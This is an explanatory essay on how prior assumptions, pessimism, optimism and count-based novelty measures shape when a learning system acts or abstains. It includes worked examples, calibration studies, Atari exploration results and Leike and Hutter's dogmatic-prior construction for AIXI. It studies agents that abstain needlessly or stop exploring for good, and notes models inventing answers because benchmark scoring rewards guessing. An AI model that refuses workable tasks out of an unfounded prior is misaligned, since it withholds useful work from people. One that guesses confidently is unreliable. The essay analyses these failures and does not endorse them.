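# How prior assumptions set an AI system's caution in unfamiliar situations

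## How a learning system comes to act or hold back

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from data, and sooner or later it meets something the data do not cover. For example, a program that reads medical scans may receive one from a new type of scanner, or a chatbot may get a question about someone who appears nowhere in its training text. The system can act anyway, abstain by taking a safe default such as doing nothing or answering "I don't know", or, in some designs, ask a person. Because the data cannot settle the choice, it depends on assumptions that the designers or the training procedure fixed earlier. Too much boldness does damage, while too much caution makes the system useless, sometimes permanently, because a system that never tries anything new cannot learn when it could have acted.

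### Agents, rewards and beliefs

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from the consequences of actions. An agent (the system that chooses) interacts with an environment (everything the agent deals with). At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, which is called the policy's value. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that reward measures performance now, while value measures it over the long run. An action that lowers the immediate reward can therefore still be the right choice.

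An agent may also have a world model, a hypothesis about what observations and rewards follow from each action. A Bayesian agent keeps many world models at once and attaches a probability to each. The probabilities it starts with are its prior. Experience then changes them according to Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior. In slightly simplified notation, the rule that Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use is

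$$w(\nu \mid h) \propto w(\nu)\, P_\nu(h),$$

where $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of world model $\nu$, $h$ is the history so far, and $P_\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gave to the observations and rewards in that history. The sign $\propto$ means that one then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Models that predicted well gain weight at the expense of models that predicted badly.

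As an invented example of the rule, suppose a system that names the bird in a photograph starts to receive pictures from a new camera. The system has two world models. Under the "harmless" model, the camera makes no difference and the system's answers are right 95% of the time. Under the "harmful" model, the colours come out wrong and the answers are right 50% of the time. If the prior gives each model a weight of 0.5, the chance that the next answer is right is the average, 72.5%. One right answer raises the weight of the harmless model to 0.655 and the chance that the next answer is right to 79.5%. A second right answer raises the weight to 0.783 and the chance to 85.2%.

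The uncertainty about the camera is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more data could remove it. Uncertainty from chance remains no matter how much data the system collects. If every picture suffers from random blur, and long records show that the system names 72.5% of blurred birds correctly, then its next answer has a 0.725 chance of being right, and more records won't change that number. Murphy describes a trap for agents whose designers reward them for encountering things they fail to predict. Such an agent can end up in front of a television showing static, because static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, even though there is nothing to learn from it.

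An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", input is one unlike the training data. Someone has to decide which differences count and how large they must be. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, represent inputs as points in space and measure unfamiliarity by distance from a familiar centre. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained a small model to distinguish the training data from new data, and scored it from 0.5 if it could not tell them apart to 1 if it always could. Photographs of a common bird taken with an unfamiliar camera might look ordinary to a person but score close to 1 on such a test.

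### A task with a threshold of 0.8

One small task will serve throughout. The system may answer or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4, and abstaining earns 0. Kang and colleagues gave these payoffs to image-recognition networks. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, then answering earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-4) = 5p - 4,$$

which is more than 0 exactly when $p > 0.8$. So at a chance of 0.795 the bird system should abstain, and at 0.852 it should answer.

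The same calculation works for penalties other than 4. A penalty of $L$ for errors gives a threshold of $L/(1+L)$, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for 3 and 0.9 for 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right gives guessing a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this to explain why chatbots invent facts, since most of the popular tests give zero for an admission of ignorance as well as for a wrong answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the idea of rejecting cases below a cost threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow.

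The threshold rests on the assumptions that the payoffs capture everything at stake and that the system learns nothing from answering that it could use later. If answering also yields information, it can be worth answering even when the chance is well below 0.8.

### Four sources of caution

Two systems with the same data can do opposite things on the same task. The difference can come from a belief that the new thing is probably bad, a rule that gives bad cases extra weight, a penalty on anything that lacks data, or a default output left over from training. People tend to call all of these "cautious" or "conservative", but the four behave quite differently.

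A system that starts with even odds on the two camera models puts its chance of being right at 0.725 and abstains. A second system starts with a weight of 0.9 on the harmless model, puts its chance at 0.905, and answers, expecting about half a point each time. Neither has seen a picture from the new camera, and they differ only in their priors. How fast experience can overturn a prior depends on its strength, meaning the number of observations it is worth.

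Now suppose that both systems start with 0.9 on the harmless model but choose by different rules. One averages over its world models and answers. The other follows a rule of Cohen and Hutter's. It takes world models in order of posterior weight until together they cover more than a set fraction of the posterior, called the level of pessimism, and then picks the policy whose worst result among those models is best. At a level of 0.95, the harmless model does not cover enough, so the system also includes the harmful one. Under the harmful model, answering has an expected value of $5 \times 0.5 - 4 = -1.5$, so the system abstains. At 0.8, the harmless model is enough, answering has an expected value of 0.75, and the system answers. This kind of caution responds only to epistemic uncertainty. If long records had established a 0.905 chance of being right, the system would have no worse model to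 include and would answer at either level.

A penalty on missing data can make a system cautious without any world models. Suppose the system has answered on ten of the new camera's pictures and got nine right. Its average reward is $(9 - 4)/10 = 0.5$, so a system that goes by averages keeps answering. A system that first subtracts $2/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of tries, gets $0.5 - 0.63 = -0.13$ and stops. The penalty applies to anything with few tries, including excellent options, so the system can stop without having estimated that the camera is bad. Penalties on untried actions are standard in systems that learn from a fixed set of records.

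The last source is the default prediction, the output a trained network drifts toward as inputs become less familiar. No one has to have chosen this output. Kang and colleagues trained one network to predict the reward of each option, including abstaining, and another only to label the image. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained increasingly often, while the ordinary classifier almost never did. The classifier had no cautious default because its training included no examples where abstaining was the correct label.

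All four look the same from outside because the system declines in each case, but they respond differently to evidence. Suppose someone marks the answers that the abstaining systems would have given, and the answers are good. The system with even odds crosses the 0.8 threshold after two good answers. The worst-case system at level 0.95 also needs two, because by then the harmless model has a weight of 0.97 and the system stops considering the harmful one. The system with the penalty needs 17 if its average stays at 0.5, because $2/\sqrt{N}$ first falls below 0.5 when $N$ is 17. The default prediction does not change until somebody retrains the network. A designer who finds a system too cautious, or not cautious enough, therefore has to know which of the four is causing the behavior before deciding what to change.

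### Optimism and pessimism

A system usually gets no feedback on answers it did not give. In the model that Liaw and Plaut study, abstaining earns zero and reveals nothing about what acting would have earned. The bird system with even odds therefore abstains, learns nothing, and has the same reason to abstain next time. If the camera is harmless, the system forgoes 0.75 points on every picture for as long as the camera is in use.

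Optimism is the classic remedy. An optimistic learner values uncertain actions at the high end of what the data allow, so that it tries them. In the simplest version, which Murphy sets out, the learner adds a bonus to the average reward of each action,

$$\text{average reward} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}},$$

and takes the action with the highest total. With $c = 2$ this is the penalty from the camera example with its sign reversed. A system with seven right answers out of ten has an average of $-0.5$, but the bonus lifts that to $0.13$ and it tries again. The bonus shrinks as tries accumulate, so an action that really is bad eventually loses its appeal.

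A pessimistic learner values uncertain actions at the low end of what the data allow, so it avoids them. Pessimistic and optimistic learners are formally similar. Cohen and Hutter modelled their pessimistic agent on an earlier optimistic one by Sunehag and Hutter, and the main change was to use the worst case among the plausible world models instead of the best case.

Whether optimism or caution is reasonable depends on how much harm a mistake does and how much the system learns from it. The bird system loses little from a mistake and learns a lot. If the camera is harmful, an optimistic system loses 1.5 points per picture on average, but each wrong answer divides the odds in favour of the harmless model by ten, while each right answer less than doubles them. A handful of pictures will usually expose the error, so the total loss is small. If the camera is harmless, optimism brings a gain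 on every future picture. The same reasoning holds in games and simulators, where an agent can fail a million times and start again.

Optimism fails when an early mistake cannot be undone. It assumes that later gains can make up for early errors, but as Liaw and Plaut point out, a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. Their theorem uses a model in which the reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower limit, and can fall steadily as inputs get further from the familiar centre. Suppose inputs come from a distribution with such long tails that their average distance from the centre is infinite. Then there is a reward function for which any learner that always acts on its first input, without checking how unfamiliar it is, has infinite expected regret. Regret here is the shortfall against the best possible choices. The infinite result depends on an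 extreme assumption about the tails, but even without it, a learner that must try everything once suffers whatever harm the worst option causes.

A companion theorem shows when caution stops helping. A learner faces $T$ inputs, all at distance $T$ from anything familiar, and acting either always earns 1 or brings a loss that grows with the distance. The learner can find out which only by acting. Acting even once risks a loss proportional to $T$, while never acting may forgo $T$ points, so no algorithm does well in both cases. When inputs come from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's cautious algorithm has an average regret per round that shrinks toward zero, but its guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows, which rules out inputs like raw images.

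Pessimism also makes sense, for a different reason, when the learner cannot gather new data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials and online education as cases where real patients and students are part of the environment, no accurate simulator exists, and early experiments could do serious harm. The alternative is to learn from records of past decisions. Optimism is justified only because trying an overrated action shows that it is overrated, and a learner confined to old records cannot try it.

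### Calibration, and where it holds

All of this assumes that the system can estimate its chance of being right. This kind of scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in each question. At thresholds equivalent to error penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

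They lacked calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Kalai and colleagues use the usual example of weather forecasting, which they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on for every other forecast. A well-calibrated system can apply the 0.8 threshold to its own confidence and gain more than it loses on average.

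But a system that is calibrated on one population of cases may not be calibrated on another. Suppose the bird system states 90% confidence on 1,000 pictures from the old camera and gets 900 right. It then states 90% on 50 pictures from the new camera and gets 25 right. On average, it gains half a point per answer on the old pictures and loses a point and a half per answer on the new ones. An auditor who pools the results finds 925 right out of 1,050, or 88%, and sees almost nothing wrong because that is close to the stated 90%.

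Moon found a similar problem with small open language models. Moon corrected each model's confidence using questions with known answers, then let the model answer only when its corrected confidence was above a threshold. When the correction and the test used the same questions, this method clearly did better at a threshold of 0.5 than simply instructing the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain", but its advantage at 0.75 was uncertain. When the correction used one collection of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and the test used another, PopQA, the method did worse than the instruction at 0.75. Both collections consist of short factual questions in English, so the change between them is much smaller than many that a system encounters in use.

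## Pseudo-counts as measures of prior strength and of novelty

The bird system's two world models allowed for only two success rates on the new camera, 95% and 50%. In practice, the rate could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so a realistic system needs a prior over the whole range. It also needs a way to tell how new a picture is, even though no two pictures are exactly alike. Researchers use the term "pseudo-count" for a different quantity in each case. A prior pseudo-count is the number of imaginary observations a prior is worth, so it measures how firmly the system holds its starting belief. A density pseudo-count uses a probability model to estimate how often similar situations have occurred before, so it measures novelty.

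The density pseudo-count can be high even when the system has no evidence about how often it succeeds. Suppose the system sees 1,000 pictures from the new camera, but nobody tells it whether it named the birds correctly. The pictures now look familiar, so their density pseudo-count is high, but the system's belief about its success rate on them is still its prior.

### Imagined successes and failures

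The standard prior for a success rate is the Beta distribution. Beta($a$, $b$) gives each rate $\theta$ a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and it behaves like a record of $a$ imagined successes and $b$ imagined failures. Updating it is just addition, as Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, set out. After $s$ real successes and $f$ real failures, Beta($a$, $b$) becomes Beta($a+s$, $b+f$), and the chance that the next answer is right is

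$$p = \frac{a+s}{a+b+s+f}.$$

The ratio of $a$ to $b$ sets the starting estimate, and the total $a+b$ sets the prior's strength. Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,10) both give a starting estimate of 0.5, but Beta(1,1) spreads its weight evenly over all rates, while Beta(10,10) puts most of its weight near 0.5.

With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 4 for a wrong one, the condition $p > 0.8$ turns into

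$$(a+s) - 4(b+f) > 0.$$

So the system in effect scores its imagined answers by the same rule as its real ones, and answers when the combined score is above zero. Beta(1,1) starts with a score of $1 - 4 = -3$, which means that the system needs to observe four straight successes before it acts. (Someone else has to mark the answers it would have given.) The same sum gives the other cases:

| Prior | First estimate | Imagined observations | Starting score | What changes the system's choice |
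|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 2 | −3 | starts after 4 straight successes |
| Beta(10,10) | 0.5 | 20 | −30 | starts after 31 straight successes |
| Beta(9,1) | 0.9 | 10 | +5 | stops after 2 straight failures |
| Beta(90,10) | 0.9 | 100 | +50 | stops after 13 straight failures |

For the two favourable priors, the starting score determines roughly how much the system can lose before it stops. If the new camera is harmful and the true rate is 50%, the Beta(9,1) system loses between 5 and 8 points before it stops, and the Beta(90,10) system loses between 50 and 53. But a lower starting score also makes the system more likely to stop using a good camera. If the camera is fine and the true rate is 90%, the Beta(9,1) system has about a 15% chance of stopping after a run of bad luck, and it then gets no more evidence. For the Beta(90,10) system, that chance is less than one in a million.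 Enough marked answers overturn any Beta prior with positive counts, though some other priors block all learning.

Nobody specifies a prior for a language model, but its predictions can suggest which prior it seems to have. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 flips of coins with heads rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and compared their predicted probability of heads on the next flip with that of a Beta(1,1) learner. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, as a learner with a strong prior around 0.5 would. Larger models frequently moved toward 0 or 1 while the Beta(1,1) estimate was still far from either. A very weak prior could explain this over the first few flips but not after dozens, when the estimate from such a prior would be close to the observed rate. This is hard to reconcile with *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), which attributes errors more to poor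 priors than to faulty updating. A single prediction can't show how strong a model's prior is, because it gives only the average of the model's belief. A model that predicts 0.5 could have the equivalent of a Beta(1,1) or a Beta(10,10) prior, and only its response to further flips would show which.

### Counts for everything that might follow an action

Actions often have more than two possible results, so the Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta with one count for each result. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues write $\phi_{s,a,s'}$ for the number of times, real and imagined, that action $a$ in state $s$ has led to state $s'$. The estimated probability of that transition is this count divided by the total for action $a$ in state $s$.

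Suppose a delivery robot reaches a door it has never used. Behind the door may be a clear corridor, a crowd, or a staircase that the robot would fall down. If the prior consists of one imagined observation of each, all three have a probability of 1/3. After six trips that all find a clear corridor, the probabilities are 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9. In the common form of the model, the counts for different actions are independent, so the probabilities for an untried action come from the prior alone. After six safe trips through this door, each outcome at the next door still has a probability of 1/3.

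The list of outcomes therefore matters. If the designer divides "clear corridor" into 98 kinds of corridor and again gives every entry a count of one, the staircase's starting probability falls from 33% to 1%. This makes the robot much bolder, even if the designer only wanted a more detailed map.

### What a first try is worth

So far, the bird system has answered only when answering pays at once. An answer also brings information, and the system can use that on later pictures. To take this into account, the Bayes-adaptive approach makes the belief part of the state. The ordinary starting point is a Markov decision process, a model of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The Bayes-adaptive version pairs each state $s$ with the current counts $\phi$, and the best achievable value with $t$ steps left is

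$$V_t(s,\phi) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}\, V_{t-1}(s',\phi') \right].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $\phi'$ is $\phi$ with one added to the count for the transition that occurred. Learning something is now a move to a state with different counts, and a policy that maximises this value is Bayes-optimal. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a belief about how slippery a track is. Early on, the Bayes-optimal driver does worse than one who already knows how slippery the track is, because learning this takes time.

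Under Beta(1,1), the bird system's first answer loses 1.5 points on average. To see what it could gain in return, suppose generously that one answer revealed the true rate. The system would then answer later pictures only if the rate were above 0.8, and would earn on average

$$\int_{0.8}^{1} (5\theta - 4)\, d\theta = 0.1$$

per picture. With fewer than 15 pictures still to come, even perfect knowledge can't repay the 1.5 points. One real answer reveals much less than the true rate, so the actual requirement is higher. For example, a system that answers until its first mistake and then stops for good comes out ahead only if there are at least 78 pictures in all. It could do somewhat better by forgiving a mistake that comes after eight or more successes, since its estimate would still be above 0.8.

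If the system starts with Beta(10,10) instead, the first answer still loses 1.5 points on average, but knowing the rate exactly would gain only about 0.00017 points per picture, because the prior leaves so little chance that the rate is above 0.8. The system would need about 8,800 further pictures to recover the loss from the first try. The prior's strength therefore matters even before any evidence arrives, since a firm belief in a middling rate makes experiments look pointless. The calculation also relies on the prior for the probability of harm. If the robot's prior assigns a 1% probability to a fall on the staircase, a Bayes-optimal robot treats the fall as a 1% risk, whatever the true risk is.

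Exact solutions are rarely feasible. For a problem with $|S|$ states, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count $|S|^t$ combinations of state and belief to consider $t$ steps ahead, so ten states and twenty steps give $10^{20}$. One exception is a choice among independent options that stay unchanged while the agent ignores them, like a row of slot machines. Gittins proved that the agent can solve this problem by calculating one number for each option and picking the highest. For larger problems, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a method that simulates possible futures instead of listing them all. Its choices approach the Bayes-optimal ones as it runs more simulations.

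Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, takes less computation. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model agent built on this template explores efficiently, as the original algorithm does. With Beta(1,1), the bird system would draw a rate above 0.8, and so answer, on 20% of its first pictures. With Beta(10,10), it would do so on about one in 630. But posterior sampling doesn't account for how much time is left. On the last picture, when information is no longer useful, an untested Beta(1,1) system would still answer 20% of the time and lose an average of 1.5 points when it did.

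### Counting situations that never repeat

All these counts depend on the agent meeting the same situation more than once. That almost never happens in a video game seen as raw pixels or in a stream of photographs, so the true count of the current situation is nearly always zero and doesn't indicate how new the situation is. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) derived a useful count from a density model, which learns from past situations and assigns a probability to any situation.

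Let $p$ be the probability that the density model gives to a situation, and let $p'$ be the probability it gives after training on that same situation once more. If the model were simply counting, there would be a count $N$ and a total $n$ such that

$$p = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad p' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}.$$

The first equation gives $n = N/p$. Putting that into the second and solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{p(1-p')}{p'-p}.$$

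Suppose $p = 0.01$ and $p' = 2/101$. Then $1-p' = 99/101$ and $p'-p = 99/10{,}100$, so $N = 1$ and $n = 100$. The model behaves as if it had seen this situation once in 100 observations. If $p$ is again 0.01 but one more observation raises it only to 0.0101, then $N$ is about 99 and $n$ about 9,900. Both situations are equally rare, but the formula distinguishes the new one from the familiar one by how much the model still changes when it sees each again.

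The two meanings of "pseudo-count" are connected when the density model starts from a Dirichlet prior. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works through a predictor with four possible observations and one imagined count for each. After an observation has occurred $N$ times, its density pseudo-count is exactly $N+1$, with the extra one coming from the prior. By the same algebra, ten imagined counts each would give $N+10$, so an observation that had never occurred would look as familiar as one seen ten times.

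### A bonus or a penalty

In the camera example, the bonus and the penalty were both multiples of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ was the number of tries. A density pseudo-count can replace $N$, so that the bonus makes an agent seek out novel situations and the penalty makes it avoid them. Suppose a familiar action has a pseudo-count of 400 and an average reward of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a pseudo-count of 4 and an average reward of 0.6. The values of $1/\sqrt{N}$ are then 0.05 and 0.5. Adding them as a bonus gives totals of 0.55 and 1.1, so the agent takes the unfamiliar action. Subtracting them as a penalty gives 0.45 and 0.1, so the agent takes the familiar action despite its lower average reward.

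*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) calls this penalty "anti-exploration" when it applies to agents that learn from a fixed set of records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) adds that the penalty has to apply to the agent's estimates of future value. The recorded actions are familiar by definition, so a penalty on their rewards alone is close to zero. The risk comes when the agent estimates future value by looking for the best next action, because that search includes actions missing from the records. With the penalty subtracted, the estimates become a kind of lower confidence bound, a value at the low end of what the data allow.

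### The record of novelty bonuses

Bellemare and colleagues tested the bonus on Atari games, especially *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has rooms full of traps and few rewards. Most published agents had average scores close to zero and left most of the first level's 24 rooms unexplored. An agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

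In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) replaced the simple density model with a neural network called PixelCNN. The new agent reached a higher top score than the old one in 52 of 57 games. *Montezuma's Revenge* was an exception, where the new agent averaged 2,514 points and the old one 3,706. In the hardest games, the bonus helped only when combined with a learning rule that passes rewards back quickly over many steps.

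These gains look smaller with a stronger agent. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) gave several kinds of bonus to one agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the original pseudo-count bonus scored 5,000 points, matching the newer methods. But in five of the six hard exploration games, the bonuses did no better than an agent that usually takes the action it rates best and occasionally acts at random. The pseudo-count agent did worse in all but one of the games that Atari researchers traditionally use for tuning, most of which are easy to explore. Much of the earlier progress on the hard games may therefore have come from better learning algorithms.

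*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies count bonuses to language models, training them to reason without settling too early on one style of solution. The researchers found density models too cumbersome at this scale, so they estimate the counts with random coin flips. Each time a piece of reasoning comes up, it gets a fresh random label made of $+1$s and $-1$s, and a network learns to predict the label. The best prediction is the average of all the labels so far. The average of $n$ fair flips has an expected square of $1/n$, so the size of the prediction gives an estimate of the count. The method improved results on mathematics and database-query problems. To avoid rewarding novelty that leads only to aimless exploration, Zhang and colleagues keep only the largest bonuses, require them to occur in runs of adjacent words, and discard material such as computer code in a mathematics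 problem where the model cannot run it.

Even an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly can choose novel observations over useful ones. Viteri and colleagues prove this with an invented machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so switches off a display of random digits and colours. The agent already knows the odds of everything the display shows, so it can learn nothing from watching it. With the four-observation predictor described above and any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that earns the largest possible count bonus skips the inspection, because the display keeps producing less common observations while the inspected machine mostly repeats the same one. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a similar problem in practice, where bonuses for novelty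 within an episode tend to give high rewards to random or uninformative states early in training.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that the novelty bonus $1/\sqrt{N}$ is never smaller than the amount their density model learns from an observation. An agent that follows the bonus therefore won't undervalue informative experiences, but it can still overvalue uninformative ones.

### What the density model treats as the same

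A density pseudo-count depends on which situations the density model groups together. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a density model means choosing a measure of similarity, and they leave open which one suits exploration. Their own model reduced each game screen to a 42 by 42 pixel greyscale image. If the bird system used such a model, images from a camera that distorted colours but not brightness would look familiar, even though wrong colours are what make the harmful camera harmful.

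The density model of Bellemare and colleagues produced a milder error of this kind in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between long periods of waiting at the bottom of the screen and of walking up. During the second waiting period, the pseudo-count for reaching the top rose slightly although the chicken never left the bottom, because the screen looks similar in both cases. By the end, the chicken had been at the bottom about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these true counts and had a different ratio.

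Pseudo-counts can also make familiar situations look new. PixelCNN keeps adjusting to whatever it has seen most recently, so old places never register as entirely familiar. Ostrovski and colleagues observed their agent repeatedly returning to one side of a room in *Montezuma's Revenge* where there was no reward. A neural density model can also overshoot in training and lower the probability it assigns to what it has just seen. The pseudo-count formula then no longer works, and Ostrovski and colleagues set the model's gain to zero. This makes the count infinite, so a training error causes the agent to treat the situation as perfectly familiar.

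A density model can wrongly give a high pseudo-count to something it has never seen. Suppose a model describes each bird picture by its camera and its time of day, and treats the two as independent. It has seen 50 night pictures from the old camera and 50 daytime pictures from the new one. It has never seen a night picture from the new camera, but it gives that combination a probability of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. One such picture would raise the probability to $(51/101)^2$, or about 0.255, so the formula gives a pseudo-count of about 37. An agent with a novelty bonus would just be slow to explore these pictures. An agent that relies on a novelty penalty for its caution would subtract only 0.16 (taking the penalty as $1/\sqrt{N}$), and might well answer on the first night picture from the new camera.

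## Priors that experience cannot correct

People often say that the choice of prior hardly matters once there is enough data. Suppose people mark 1,000 of the bird system's answers and find 900 of them right. A system that began with Beta(10,10), an estimate of 0.5, now puts its chance of being right at 0.892. One that began with Beta(9,1), an estimate of 0.9, puts it at 0.900.

Something similar holds for far more varied hypotheses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a learner that predicts a sequence of bits and gives some prior weight to every pattern a computer program could produce. Patterns with shorter programs get more weight, so the prior depends on the programming language. But switching languages changes the total number of wrong predictions by at most a constant.

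In both cases, the data arrive whatever the learner does, but an agent that acts influences which data it gets. If its prior makes an action look bad, the agent avoids the action, gets no data about it, and so keeps the same belief. The Beta(9,1) system that abandons a good camera after a run of bad luck is a mild case of this self-confirming avoidance; in the worst cases, the agent never explores at all.

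### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct such a case for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a Bayesian agent whose world models include every computable environment. It always takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, giving later rewards less weight. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is a useful test case because its failures can't come from a missing hypothesis or a shortage of computing power.

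The construction starts from any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always abstain", and any ordinary prior over worlds. Let $\xi$ be the average of all those worlds, weighted by the prior. Leike and Hutter then define one further world, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, everything in $\nu$ happens with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero and stays there for ever, an outcome that Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new prior mixes the two. Once the weights add up to one, they are

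$$w(\nu) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad w(\xi) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the designer of the prior picks. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threatening world has a weight of 10/11 and the ordinary mixture has 1/11.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two give every history $h$ the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{w(\nu \mid h)}{w(\xi \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu)\, P_\nu(h)}{w(\xi)\, P_\xi(h)} = \frac{w(\nu)}{w(\xi)} = 10.$$

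After a million steps, the odds are still ten to one.

Now compare the agent's options. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Leaving $\pi$ is worth nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture. Its value is therefore at most

$$\frac{10}{11}\cdot 0 + \frac{1}{11}\cdot 1 \approx 0.09.$$

Following $\pi$ has the same value in both. Whenever that value is above $\varepsilon = 0.1$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice. The agent stops following $\pi$ only if it comes to expect almost no value from it, because then it has little to lose.

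Suppose the bird system has a dogmatic prior built around "always abstain". Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its rewards are 0 for a wrong answer, 0.8 for abstaining and 1 for a right answer. It expects 0.8 per picture from abstaining and at most 0.09 from ever answering, so it never answers, even if it would get every bird right. The 0.09 is calculated by assuming a perfect score from then on in the ordinary mixture, so it already includes the value of anything the system could learn by answering. Abstaining therefore also has the higher expected reward in the Bayes-adaptive calculation.

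This agent rules out no world in advance, and it updates its beliefs correctly. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. An auditor who compared the agent's predictions with what happened would find no errors, because all its false predictions are about actions it never took.

### What this means for AIXI

A suitable dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy whose expected rewards stay above some minimum. For example, if a task pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 per bit. AIXI can get stuck with this policy, although guessing by coin toss would earn an average of 1/2. When choosing among slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine with an average payout above zero. For some priors, doing nothing is almost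 the best policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of prior.

Other Bayesian agents are vulnerable to the same problem if their designers can reweight the prior freely. One exception is when no action permanently closes off any part of the environment and the agent plans further and further ahead as time passes. Exploring everything then takes up a share of its planning horizon that shrinks toward zero, and the agent learns to act optimally.

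Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes it. A rule could allow only programming languages that can describe ordinary worlds almost as briefly as some reference language does, but a dogmatic language with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would pass easily, since it needs at most 4 extra bits. The rule could also require that the reference language can describe the permitted language briefly. A dogmatic language can meet this requirement too, because the length of its description depends mainly on the length of the program for $\pi$, and "always abstain" is a very short program. Both requirements also depend on someone's choice of reference language.

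A milder failure can occur without a contrived prior. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau that applies to every prior giving positive weight to all computable environments. The agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2, or an exploratory one that leads through a long stretch of zero reward and back to the start. After enough unrewarded trips, any Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring for good. But in another computable environment that looks identical up to that point, the exploratory route later starts to give a reward of 1. The agent never finds out, and from then on its value is 1/2 below the best possible. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

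### Adding exploration

One repair is to make the agent explore more than its own calculation recommends. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, normally acts like AIXI. When the most it could expect to learn exceeds a threshold, it switches to gathering information for its full planning horizon. If that horizon grows slowly enough, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero whatever the prior. Optimism can also achieve this kind of learning.

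Leike proves a related result for a version of posterior sampling in which the agent sticks with each world it draws for a while before drawing again. The agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class. The dogmatic prior illustrates why random draws help. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary mixture, and the agent then follows the best policy for that world, which may well mean leaving $\pi$. If hell does not exist, the first positive reward after the agent leaves $\pi$ rules it out permanently.

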